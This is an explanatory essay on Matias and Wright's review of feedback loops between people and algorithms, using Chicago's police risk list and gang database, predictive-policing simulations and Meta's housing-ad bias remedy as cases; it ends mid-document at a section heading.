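# J. Nathan Matias and Lucas Wright on assessing the impact of human-algorithm feedback loops

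## The 2022 essay and what it argues

Much of the software that ranks news, places advertisements or recommends videos is adaptive, meaning that its behaviour changes in response to what people do, without further work by its engineers. People also change what they do in response to the software, which creates a feedback loop. In *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (2022), J. Nathan Matias and Lucas Wright argue that nobody can yet reliably predict or prevent the harm from these loops, and that assessing the software alone will miss the problem.

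Matias and Wright both worked in the communication department at Cornell University. Matias, an assistant professor, had founded the Citizens and Technology Lab, which, according to Just Tech's profile of Nathan Matias, tests ideas for preventing harassment together with communities on Reddit, Wikipedia and Twitter. Wright was a graduate student who had earlier researched online extremism and content moderation, according to Just Tech's profile of him. Their essay is dated 1 March 2022, the day the Social Science Research Council, an international nonprofit, launched Just Tech, its website on technology and social justice. It is a "field review", which Just Tech's *Field Reviews* page defines as a brief, agenda-setting report that experts write and peer-review, so it surveys other people's research and contains no experiment of its own. Matias and Wright wrote it as a practical tool for regulators,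 advocates, journalists, scientists and engineers. Their stated goal is social justice in a broad sense, covering fair policing and pay, voting rights, health, and what people come to believe about one another.

### Feedback, assessments and audits

Human-algorithm feedback is a cycle in which an algorithm reacts to people who are also reacting to the algorithm. It can happen with just one person, as when a phone keyboard suggests words, the writer accepts some of them, and the keyboard adjusts later suggestions to what the writer has typed. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) measured only half of this cycle, the keyboard's effect on the writer. In the experiment, 109 people each captioned twelve images. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed suggestions for the remaining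 four only when the software was confident of them. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the software had not predicted. Matias and Wright cite the experiment for the claim that such keyboards make language less creative, which goes somewhat beyond the findings on length and predictability.

The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 involved many participants. According to CNNMoney's (2010) summary of US financial regulators' account, a large investor used a program to sell futures contracts, which traders use to bet on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells at great speed, and other buyers absorbed the contracts at first. As trading volume rose, the program responded by sending out more sell orders. Buyers became scarce, the fall spread to individual shares, and the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points,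 briefly erasing $1 trillion before it regained much of the loss.

Matias and Wright describe flash crashes as a spiral in which humans begin to sell and algorithms join in. The regulators' account fits that description loosely, since a program did the selling that set off the crash and much of the trading around it was also automatic. But the case supports Matias and Wright's main point, because the danger came from how the program's rule combined with everyone else's reactions, and testing the program by itself would probably not have exposed it.

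An impact assessment identifies a system's effects, judges them, assigns responsibility and recommends action. Matias and Wright take the idea from Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report in which Emanuel Moss and colleagues studied how such assessments work for the environment, human rights and privacy. Moss and colleagues favoured the model because it combines describing harms with finding out who must remedy them. They also warned against reducing it to self-assessment and narrow technical metrics.

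An audit is smaller in scope than an impact assessment. It is a structured test of how a system treats different people or inputs, and outsiders often carry it out. An audit can provide evidence for an assessment, but it doesn't settle who should act on that evidence. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes both as part of a growing set of accountability methods and notes that much about assessments is still undecided, including what counts as an impact and who decides.

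### The argument

The essay opens with two cases. Immigration agents seized Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez in Chicago after police software had listed him as a risk, and stolen photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence climbed Reddit's rankings as users clicked on them. Matias and Wright argue that the usual test of an algorithm, which looks for bias, would have protected neither person. Bias here means a measurable tendency of a decision-maker to err against or penalise one group more than another. They hold that bias is a standard for judges, whereas an adaptive algorithm works like a mirror. The case of Facebook's housing advertisements tests this claim. They also think equal treatment is too small a goal, because nobody would be better off if Reddit spread stolen pictures of famous men just as widely.

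On this view, adaptive algorithms do not create injustice on their own, but they amplify it when the laws, institutions or habits around them are unjust. The same mechanism can help a protest movement. In the summer of 2020, Black Lives Matter activists organised marches and started hashtags, and social media rankings promoted the posts. Journalists noticed the attention and changed how they wrote about police violence. Their coverage brought more people to the protests, and the rankings promoted the new protesters' posts as well. A rule that weakened all feedback loops of this kind would also weaken those that help protest movements.

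Feedback makes each task of an impact assessment harder. To identify an effect, an assessor needs a concept to measure. Researchers on discrimination have had the statistical idea of bias since the 1950s, but researchers on feedback have no equivalent. Assessors also cannot judge an effect by its mechanism, because the same kind of feedback may amplify a protest or a harassment campaign. Responsibility is harder to assign when people and software are both constantly changing, since the software may behave differently next month even if nobody has edited it.

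Recommending action is the hardest step, because the change might have to come from the algorithm, from people or from both. Matias and Wright compare the problem to school segregation in the United States. Civil rights activists won the legal fight against it in the mid-twentieth century, yet more than sixty years later most students of colour still attend segregated schools with far fewer resources. Instagram's restrictions on searches for self-harm and eating disorders, they say, failed in a similar way. They cite Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that scientists could not yet tell whether a given algorithm would promote or hinder misinformation. Rob Kitchin goes further and doubts that general knowledge of how to change algorithms is attainable, while the economist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Matias and Wright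 report both views without choosing between them.

### Six patterns of impact

Since assessment starts with naming effects, Matias and Wright collect six patterns that people have begun to name.

| Pattern | What happens | Harmful example | Beneficial use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing | Personalised software makes people's behaviour more consistent with their own past | Teenagers of colour search for people who look like them and get results that repeat stereotypes | None given |
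| Herding | Rankings draw people towards what is already popular | Rankings inflame harassment mobs in societies that normalise violence against women | The spread of Black Lives Matter's message |
| Suppressing | Software comes to show something less, or to fewer people | Advertising systems show fewer job and housing ads to women and people of colour | Slowing misinformation meant to keep people of colour from voting |
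| Clustering | Software groups strangers who behave alike | Hate groups grow | People with the same illness find one another and campaign for fairer care |
| Dividing | Groups grow more separate, more opposed and less understanding of each other | Political polarisation in the United States | None for algorithms, though political organisers have long built power by shaping groups |
| Optimizing | Pricing and market software steers people towards someone else's goal | Uber's software nudges drivers to take fewer breaks and accept worse-paid work | A proposal to use such software for economic reparations |

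Matias and Wright want ways of assessing feedback that are at least as useful and powerful as the idea of bias, but the six patterns do not meet that standard. Bias can be calculated, for instance by comparing error rates between groups, while none of the six has a measure or a threshold. The patterns also overlap. Reddit's vote-based ranking is an example of herding when it lifts a post and of suppressing when it buries the views of a minority. The cause of dividing is also in doubt, as Matias and Wright admit, because polarisation and racial resentment are older than the algorithms, and powerful politicians and media companies profit from sustaining them. The list is more useful as a set of prompts, because an assessor who checked only for unequal error rates would not think to ask whether a recommender was helping a hate group to recruit.

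### Two kinds of knowledge and eight remedies

Matias and Wright want two kinds of knowledge to support recommendations. Context-specific knowledge concerns a particular system at a particular time, and lets people spot a problem and respond as it happens. Facebook gathers it when it monitors billions of users to decide which posts to remove. Outsiders mostly lack it because companies resist transparency. A law requiring inspections like those for cars would not be enough, because the necessary testing technology and staff do not exist. General knowledge applies across situations and algorithms, so policymakers could use it to prevent harm. It might come from computer simulations, mathematical proofs or social science theories of behaviour.

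Matias and Wright are cautious about the available remedies. They think a ban suits a system when its harms strongly outweigh its benefits and nobody has yet learned to manage those harms. Their example is a California city that banned predictive policing in 2020. They call it Santa Clara, but the Reuters story they cite, *California City Bans Predictive Policing in U.S. First* (Asher-Schapiro, 2020), correctly identifies it as Santa Cruz. The case is also weak evidence of what a ban does, because KQED reported that the city's police had stopped using the software in 2017. Matias and Wright argue that bans could do damage in other cases. Moderation algorithms have known discrimination problems, but they also protect marginalised groups from hate, and removing them could expose millions of people to threats.

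Companies can redesign an algorithm, and they often announce that they have, but Matias and Wright say it is impossible to know what the changes accomplished without systematic public evidence. Another option is to exclude the people who push an algorithm in harmful directions. Reddit quarantined and then banned several communities with a history of manipulating its rankings to amplify hatred, and one community of colour there keeps white users out of some conversations. Matias and Wright don't say how well these exclusions work. They think laboratory tests before release, such as those using software that simulates people reading a news feed, are only as good as the simulation is realistic.

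Enforcement after the fact can also be difficult. The US Federal Trade Commission announced in 2021 that it would consider using its rules on unfair or deceptive practices against companies that make or use racially biased algorithms, but it may struggle to prove deception if the makers could not predict what their algorithm would do. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which are a blunter tool. Under a June 2010 rule described by CNNMoney, they halt trading in a share for five minutes once its price has swung 10% within the previous five. Circuit breakers work without any theory of why the spiral began, but they need a measure as clear as a share price, and harassment and polarisation have no such measure. Matias and Wright point to internet shutdowns as a cruder, related measure, which some governments impose during elections and human rights advocates widely criticise.

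Matias and Wright most favour field experiments, which are randomised tests in a real setting instead of a laboratory. With public consent, careful oversight and as few participants as possible, these can show which policies work and which backfire. Matias's own lab uses this method, and its trial on Reddit later appeared as *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*. They are least enthusiastic about limits on data collection. They find no evidence that such limits have a beneficial effect on feedback, and the limits can lead to colour-blind policies that hinder efforts to correct inequality. On hiring more diverse teams, they warn that newcomers responsible for ethics often struggle to make changes that senior leaders would be better placed to make.

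Their three closing recommendations follow from this. Impact assessments will fail if they cover only algorithms and leave out the human causes of a problem. They can do more harm than good without new knowledge, meaning both general science and systems that detect problems as they occur. And they must include affected communities as equal partners in understanding and solving problems. Under the second recommendation, a regulator could reasonably conclude that it should wait, since the knowledge may not exist and an assessment without it may do harm. Matias and Wright plainly do not want that, but they give no rule for when an assessment based on little evidence is still worth making.

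### Nick Clegg's objection

This kind of uncertainty is convenient for companies, and Matias and Wright use Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, as their example. They summarize him as arguing that predictable algorithms respond to unpredictable humans, that the company therefore bears less responsibility, and that it should police people more closely instead of having its algorithms regulated.

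Clegg (2021) actually makes a milder argument in *You and the Algorithm*. In the full text, which SmartCompany reprinted, Clegg compares the Facebook feed to a dinner for which one partner shops and the other cooks. Users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the software orders the resulting posts, so Clegg calls ranking "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms". Clegg adds that private messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp also carry polarising content although they rank nothing, and concludes that people should examine their own behaviour before they blame machines. But Clegg never calls users unpredictable. Clegg states that Facebook's decision makers set the algorithms' parameters, and calls for democratically elected institutions to set new rules. Clegg also reports that a 2018 ranking change cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, which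 is hard to reconcile with the idea that only users can change.

The objection still has force because Matias and Wright share its premise that people and software produce the outcome together. They reply that companies use scientific disagreement to avoid regulation and that society needs better science. That may well be true, but it is a comment on motives and does not explain why a company should be held responsible for a spiral that its users help to create. Their comparison with a mirror even helps Clegg, since people don't hold a mirror responsible for what it reflects.

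A better answer is that whoever picks an algorithm's goal is responsible for that choice, however users behave. This answer draws partly on Clegg's own concession about who sets the parameters, and partly on an interview Matias gave for Human Centered's *Bridging Adaptive Algorithms and the Public Good*. Matias explained that companies turn business priorities, such as advertising revenue or user retention, into metrics and set the software to repeat whatever raises them. He described the news feed as a mirror, but "not an unbiased mirror". The point about messaging apps doesn't refute this answer. It shows that people produce hateful material unaided, which Matias and Wright never denied, but it doesn't show how much ranking adds.

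Clegg's other remedy was to give users more control, such as an easier switch to a chronological feed. *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User*, a reply in Tech Policy Press, disputed the underlying assumption that users are rational people in a position to make informed decisions. Clegg had partly conceded the point by writing that users have limited insight into why a post appears.

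Unpredictability does not excuse the company that releases the software either. In the interview, Matias recalled an old oil field in Kern County, California, where drillers knew how to sink wells but not how to prevent spills. The ground beside one well is still black a century later. Companies that cannot prevent harm fall back on moderation, which Matias described as policing users to protect the algorithms from them. Moderation will keep growing if the science does not improve. This is a good argument for a duty to test and monitor, but it does not establish liability for a particular injury. A court would want to know whether the injury would have happened without the ranking, and Matias and Wright say scientists often cannot determine this.

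### The 2023 comment in Nature

A lawsuit raised that question a year later. Matias (2023) opened *Humans and algorithms work together*, a comment in Nature, with Gonzalez v. Google, then before the US Supreme Court. ISIS had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a US student, in Paris in 2015. Her father's suit claimed that Google was responsible because YouTube's recommendations had promoted videos that radicalised the killers. Google claimed immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The court left the question open. In the Human Centered interview, Matias said the court had found the family's case too weak to consider in greater depth.

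The essay had named patterns, and the comment called for a science to classify, explain and forecast them and to work with affected communities on ways of preventing harm, according to a summary by the University of Auckland. The comment also added the cases of professional networks whose algorithms had affected how people moved between jobs and generative AI programs that had learned to mimic racist hate speech.

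Matias was working on an early attempt at forecasting. Without access to Reddit's code or data, the project had tracked which discussions the site's recommender promoted and found that promotion correlated with the rate of harassment. The project was also building a model to warn people before harassment occurred. The correlation does not show that promotion causes harassment, but a warning can be useful even when the cause is unknown. Matias expected the larger programme to take 10 to 20 years.

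## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

From 2012 to 2019, the Chicago police used a series of computer models to estimate who was likely to shoot someone or be shot. For most of that time, they called the output the Strategic Subject List. Matias and Wright call the list "a popularity ranking for policing" and present it as a feedback loop that hurt people. They say each patrol gave the software new information about whom officers had met, the software moved people with more police contact up the list, and officers then focused on those people even more.

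Matias and Wright's example of a person in this loop is Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, whom immigration agents tackled in his home in March 2017 and who was then detained for ten months. Matias and Wright write that the police added him to the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting, and they suggest that this explains the raid. But a different police record seems to have led the agents to his home.

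### Two police systems

Catalan-Ramirez, a mechanic from Guatemala, lived in the Back of the Yards neighbourhood. His lawyers blamed the city's gang database, where officers record people they suspect of being in street gangs. According to their complaint in *Catalan-Ramirez v. Wong* (2017), officers added him to the database twice. In June 2015, two officers found him outside a neighbour's home, wrote that he was loitering in Latin Saints territory, and recorded him as a member of that gang. In November 2016, two other officers arrested him for missing a stop sign and driving on a suspended licence, and recorded him as a member of the Satan Disciples, a rival gang. The shooting happened on 15 January 2017, after both entries.

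The city settled in December 2017. The police issued a letter stating that they "cannot verify" his gang membership, as Injustice Watch reported. His lawyers wrote that a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer had confirmed getting the gang label from the Chicago police, but the police denied tipping off ICE, according to The Intercept's *Caught in a Gang Dragnet and Detained by ICE* (2018). ICE lawyers later used Chicago police records against him in immigration court.

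The sources that Matias and Wright cite for the case also concern gang records. Moreno, in *Chicago Settles Suit With Immigrant Falsely Accused of Gang Ties*, attributes the raid to his being mistakenly identified as a gang member, and Neves (2017) names the database in the title, *Man Whose False Inclusion in CPD Gang Database Made him ICE Target*. Only the essay appears to place him on the Strategic Subject List.

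His lawyers blamed the database "and/or another mechanism" for tracking suspected gang members. That wording could include the risk list, but the dates make this unlikely. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), people, including shooting victims, received a score only if police had arrested them in the four years before a calculation. The scores in use in March 2017 dated from August 2016, before both his traffic arrest and his shooting. He could have had one only through an earlier arrest, and the press accounts mention none. The office also found that the police had shared scores with the county sheriff, the mayor's office and the county prosecutor. It did not name ICE, although any agency that could read arrest reports could have seen some scores.

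So the essay appears to merge two systems, which is an understandable mistake because they were connected. Version 5 of the list used gang affiliation as an input, and The Intercept described the published version as the closest thing to a public record of who was in the gang database.

Officers decide whom to enter in the gang database, so it is not an adaptive algorithm, but people and records can still reinforce each other. In *Chicagoans for an End to the Gang Database v. City of Chicago* (2018), residents' groups and four individuals alleged that officers could justify a gang label by citing gang information already in the police computer system, that labels were permanent, and that officers used them to choose whom to stop. One plaintiff, Jonathan Warner, said that police had stopped him repeatedly after labelling him in 2015, and that an officer had falsely arrested him in 2017 because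 of the label. It is less clear that Catalan-Ramirez was in such a loop, because his second entry named a rival gang, which suggests that the second pair of officers had not simply copied the first.

The correction also weakens the essay's claim that testing for bias could not have protected him. The plaintiffs in the 2018 case compared the people police stopped in 2014 and 2015 with the people police added to the database. White people made up 9.9% of those stopped and 2.4% of those added, while Latino people made up 16.9% and 21.3%. The comparison does not prove bias, because gang membership may differ between the groups. But it is a standard check on human decisions, and the police could have run it before the 2017 raid.

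### Version 1.0 and the RAND evaluation

The list still deserves attention as a possible feedback loop because Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated its first version in the field for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

The Illinois Institute of Technology built version 1.0, which scored people with past arrests by their connections to homicide victims. If police arrested Adam with Ben, who later became a homicide victim, Adam has a first-degree link. If police arrested Adam with Carl, and separately arrested Carl with Dan, who later became a victim, Adam has a second-degree link. The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Its developers assumed that risk rises faster as links accumulate. For some people with many links, the model produced odds thousands of times those of the general public, so the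 developers capped the score at "500+".

The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone at the cap. Staff then vetted the names against their own intelligence and removed some high scorers. The final list of 426 people went into use on 26 March 2013. Commanders got little guidance on how to use it. Most told their officers to contact the people listed, either at home or when they happened to see them.

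The police would not assign people to the list at random, but their vetting had left similar people off it. Saunders and colleagues began with 17,754 arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to match the listed group on age, arrests, earlier police contact and other characteristics. After weighting, this comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than the listed group's, so the researchers also adjusted for that. They could not adjust for anything the vetting staff knew that was not in the data.

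Over the following year the list did little to prevent violence. Three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The city's homicide rate was falling, but the decline had begun before the list existed.

Being listed did change people's contact with the police. Those on the list were 39% more likely than the comparison group to have any recorded interaction with officers, including stops, arrests, court appearances and being the victim of a crime. They were about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form officers use to record a stop. Arrests overall did not rise significantly. The researchers cautioned that some of the increase might reflect extra paperwork, because commanders had told officers to make contact with people on the list.

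People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. Only nine people on the list were arrested, against five in the matched group, and this was the only significant result among five measures of gun violence. The extra police contact did not statistically explain the difference. The police suggested that detectives had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped to solve crimes, but detectives were also using a prediction that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect them.

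The evaluation therefore supports half of the essay's loop, that being listed leads to more police contact. It did not test the other half, that contact raises the score. That effect was weak by design in version 1.0, because a stop without an arrest added nothing to a person's score, and an arrest counted only if it linked the person to someone who became a homicide victim. The study followed individuals, so it cannot show that the list increased policing of whole neighbourhoods, although Matias and Wright cite it for that claim.

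When RAND published its results in August 2016, the police replied that they were already using version 5. The reply was fair in that version 5 no longer used co-arrests. It scored people on their age at latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, their history as victims, their gang affiliation and the trend in their involvement in crime. The Institute had also reported better predictions from a later model, in which 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But outsiders had tested only an earlier version, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. Anyone who evaluates a changing system faces this problem, because the operator can say that the published results describe an old version.

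### How adaptive the list was

Police attention could more plausibly affect a person's score in Version 5. Closer policing can lead to more drug and weapons arrests, and both counted toward the score. Gang affiliation also counted, and an officer could record it after a stop without making an arrest. But this feedback loop required someone to recalculate the scores, and nobody did so between August 2016 and January 2019, so stops and arrests during that period did not change them.

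The list was hardly adaptive by the essay's own definition, because people had to produce every new set of scores. The police removed names from their data and sent it to the Institute, where researchers calculated the scores, and the police then matched the results to names again. A slow feedback loop may have operated between versions of the list before August 2016, but nobody measured it. The scores were not changing in March 2017, when ICE arrested Catalan-Ramirez.

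Because the scores were frozen, people who should have lost theirs after four years without an arrest kept them, and the police had no score for anyone first arrested after August 2016. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. All sworn personnel could look up the scores, and officers had begun to mention them in arrest reports. A high score could lead to an official warning visit, after which a person might face harsher charges if arrested again.

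Officers also misunderstood what the scores meant. The police had identified about 16% of the people with version 5 scores as gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought it was everyone. An assessment of the software alone would have missed this harmful human reaction to its output. This supports the essay's broader argument, even though the feedback loop it describes is largely unproven.

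The program ended on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. Matias and Wright date the end to 2020 and credit lawsuits, research and public pressure. Those may have contributed, but the loss of funding explains the end at least as well. The police had no plan to fund the program after the grant, and by August 2019 they had not obtained the model from the Institute.

### How a runaway loop can arise

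Software that predicts where crime will happen gives a clearer case of feedback than a list of people does. Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues analysed this kind of software in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Police send patrols to the places the software predicts, and the crimes they find there become data for the next prediction.

In a simple example of how this can go wrong, two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police records list 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each day, one patrol goes to one of the districts and finds one crime there. After 100 days, the recorded totals depend on how the police choose where to send the patrol and how they count the crimes it finds.

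| Rule | Expected records after 100 more finds | First district's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose each district with a chance equal to its share of the records | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| Always choose the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Choose as in the first rule, but count each find more heavily if a patrol was unlikely to go there | 160 and 140 | About 53% |

The original error persists under the first rule. The first district gets 60% of the patrols, so on average it supplies 60% of the new finds, and the data appear to confirm the prediction. The share varies by chance between runs, but over time the second district overtakes the first in only about one run in fifty. If the first district really had slightly more crime, this rule would eventually send almost every patrol there.

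The second rule produces the runaway loop. No patrol visits the second district, so its count stays at 40 while the first district's count grows. After patrols have found 900 crimes, the first district has 96% of the records, although both districts still have the same amount of crime.

The third rule corrects the data by counting each crime found as 1 divided by the chance that a patrol would go to that district. At the start, a crime found in the first district counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and one found in the second counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Since 0.6 × 1.67 and 0.4 × 2.5 both equal 1, each district's record grows by an average of one crime a day. The original gap of 20 matters less as the totals grow, and after 1,000 days the expected records are 1,060 and 1,040. The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, because weighting cannot recover crimes that no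 patrol was there to find, so it could not fix the second rule.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed correcting the data that go into the software without changing the software. They found that crimes reported by residents dampen the feedback loop but do not remove it. These reports dampen the loop because they do not depend on where patrols go.

Before release, developers can use proofs and simulations to compare designs, or to check whether a correction works when its assumptions are true. A proof can show that a design will produce runaway feedback whenever certain conditions hold. A simulation covers only the cases someone tries, but it can handle more complicated behaviour. In simulators for recommendation software, for example, the recommender learns from the clicks of artificial users, whose tastes and rule for choosing what to click are assumed.

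A simulation's weak point is its assumptions. The two-district example assumes that patrols do not deter crime, that they find it equally easily in both places, and that officers go where the software sends them. A simulation of Chicago's list would have needed an assumption about what officers do with a name, which nobody could have learned from the code. Even the commanders did not agree on it. RAND's researchers watched 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds never mentioned the list.

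Some of the list's limits were predictable without simulation. Saunders and colleagues note that even a person at very high risk of homicide might have a 1% chance of being killed in a year. That comes to about four deaths among 426 such people, so even a perfect intervention could have prevented only about 1% of the city's homicides.

### Residents' challenges to the two systems

The evidence about Catalan-Ramirez's gang labels emerged largely because his family and local activists pursued it. His partner, Celene Adame, filmed part of the arrest and contacted the broadcaster Telemundo, where a journalist introduced her to immigrants' rights groups. One of them, Organized Communities Against Deportations, obtained the police records of his database entries. His lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center learned of the case through the same group, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Northwestern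 lawyers settle for release of immigrant incorrectly identified as gang member*. Adame spoke to the press after each court hearing. ICE released Catalan-Ramirez in January 2018.

Organized Communities Against Deportations also helped bring the 2018 lawsuit over the gang database, which by then listed more than 128,000 adults, 95% of them Black or Latino. The case ended in September 2020 with settlements for the four individual plaintiffs, and the groups withdrew their claims. In a statement published by the MacArthur Justice Center (2020), they called the result "a drop in the bucket" for the tens of thousands of people still in the database.

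Residents' influence on the risk list is harder to trace. Matias and Wright write that affected communities had to force officials to listen, but they cite Neves for this, who was writing about the gang database. The public first saw the list in detail in May 2017, when the police released a redacted copy to the Chicago Sun-Times in response to a lawsuit. Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago then found that 67.5% of the people it marked as gang-affiliated had no arrest for a violent offence or for unlawful use of a weapon.

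The police planned to replace the gang database with the Criminal Enterprise Information System. As part of the 2020 resolution, they agreed to publish the age and race of the people they add to the new database and the reasons for adding them, according to WTTW News' *Lawsuit Over Gang Database Dismissed as City Officials Agree to Alter Policy*. The coalition said it would press the city council to ban such databases.

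## Facebook's housing ads and whether an adaptive algorithm can be tested for bias

The residents who sued over Chicago's gang database looked for bias by comparing the people officers stopped with the people officers labelled as gang members. Matias and Wright's strongest claim is that such a check can't work on adaptive algorithms, which "cannot be tested for bias" because they are mirrors and not judges. A judge can reach the wrong verdict about someone, but Reddit's engineers built its ranking to show whatever was popular, so stolen photographs at the top of the page were not an error by that standard.

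The claim could mean that nobody can run such a test, or that passing one would not make the outcome just. Matias and Wright's main support is their remark that society would be no better off if Chicago also overpoliced white neighbourhoods. That supports only the second reading, and it assumes that someone could measure whether the policing had become equal. Other parts of the essay also imply that tests are possible. Matias and Wright say that ad systems suppress job and housing ads for some groups, which nobody could know without measuring it. They note that researchers have used audit studies since the 1970s to study discrimination by people and algorithms.

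Facebook's ad delivery system automatically chooses which of the targeted users see an ad. Because it learns from users' responses, it is a good case for deciding whether an adaptive algorithm can be tested for bias.

### Measuring skew by buying ads

When Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also favours ads it predicts the user will find relevant, based partly on how people responded to earlier ads. If women seldom click on ads for lumber jobs, Facebook may show women fewer of them, which gives women fewer chances to click.

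In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured the result from outside Facebook by buying hundreds of ads for over $8,500. They aimed the ads at the same audience and varied the budget or the content, so their targeting could not explain a difference in who saw them. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so they built audiences in which a viewer's location indicated race.

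Identical ads reached audiences that were over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones. Some users are more valuable to advertisers than others, and an advertiser with little money loses the auctions for those users. An ad's content affected its audience much more than its budget did. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and cosmetics ads could reach one that was over 90% female.

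The ads for real jobs and homes also reached skewed audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The audiences for some housing ads were over 72% Black, while those for others were about 51% Black. Ali and colleagues cautioned that these figures described their own ads and not housing or job ads in general.

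Ali and colleagues also ran ads with stereotypically male and female images made more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden image. Viewers could not have been reacting to a picture they couldn't see, so the skew must have come largely from Facebook's automated estimate of who would find the ad relevant. That estimate probably reflects how earlier users behaved, but Facebook was applying it to people who had not yet reacted to anything, which is closer to prejudging them than to mirroring them.

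Researchers can therefore test an adaptive algorithm for bias. Matias and Wright are right that a ranking has no correct answer from which to calculate an error rate, but Ali and colleagues needed only a fair comparison between two ads. They measured skew over the short life of an ad, however, so their experiments do not show how much the cycle of clicks and predictions increases it over months or years.

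### The settlement with Meta

In 2019 Facebook settled an earlier lawsuit by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. The agreement did not change much about how Facebook's software delivered ads. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's software relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the settlement of the 2022 case (Justice Department, 2022).

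Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act but a trivial sum for the company. The more important terms required Meta to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a new system, which it called the Variance Reduction System, to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing ads.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Meta first takes a sample of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. As a baseline, it calculates what share of all the ads these users saw in that time went to each gender and racial group. Once the housing ad is running, Meta calculates the same shares for that ad. Gender comes from what users report about themselves. Meta does not record race, so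 it estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the ad's audience. Suppose the baseline is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the ad's audience is 12%, 16%, 62% and 10%. The gaps of 8, 4, 12 and 0 percentage points add up to 24, so the variance is 12%. To match the baseline, Meta would have to move 12% of the ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) from white users to Black and Hispanic users.

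The system moves impressions by changing the advertiser's bid. In Meta's auctions, an ad's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. For example, an ad with a bid of 2, a response chance of 5% and a quality score of 0.02 has a total value of 0.12, so it loses to an ad with a total value of 0.13. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.14 and the ad wins. A machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower the bid. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender. Meta keeps measuring the variance while the ad runs, so the correction can adjust as people's responses change.

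Meta's system builds a bias test into an adaptive algorithm, which acts on the result. But the baseline is not neutral, because it counts users by how many ads they already see. A group that sees fewer ads overall therefore has a smaller share of the baseline. The system can bring a housing ad into line with Meta's usual delivery even if no one has checked whether that delivery is fair.

### Targets and results

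In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets for the percentage of housing ads whose variance had to stay within 5% or 10%, and named the consulting firm Guidehouse as outside reviewer. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, issued in March 2024, covers September to December 2023. Its October report of the same title covers May to August 2024. The results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions were as follows.

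| Variance measured by | Limit | Target share of ads within limit | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Even so, in the later period almost a third of the larger ads had a variance by race of more than 5%.

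Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly in both periods, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test ads of its own. Meta also proposed the firm and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse checked Meta's method on artificial data, which led Meta to discover that in late 2023 only about 73% of the user samples behind the baseline were as large as it had requested. Guidehouse estimated that this fault had too small an effect to change the outcome.

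Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* was last updated in January 2025 and lists no reporting period after August 2024. It is unclear whether Meta kept meeting the targets after that or has kept the system running since oversight ended.

### Fairer delivery to fewer people

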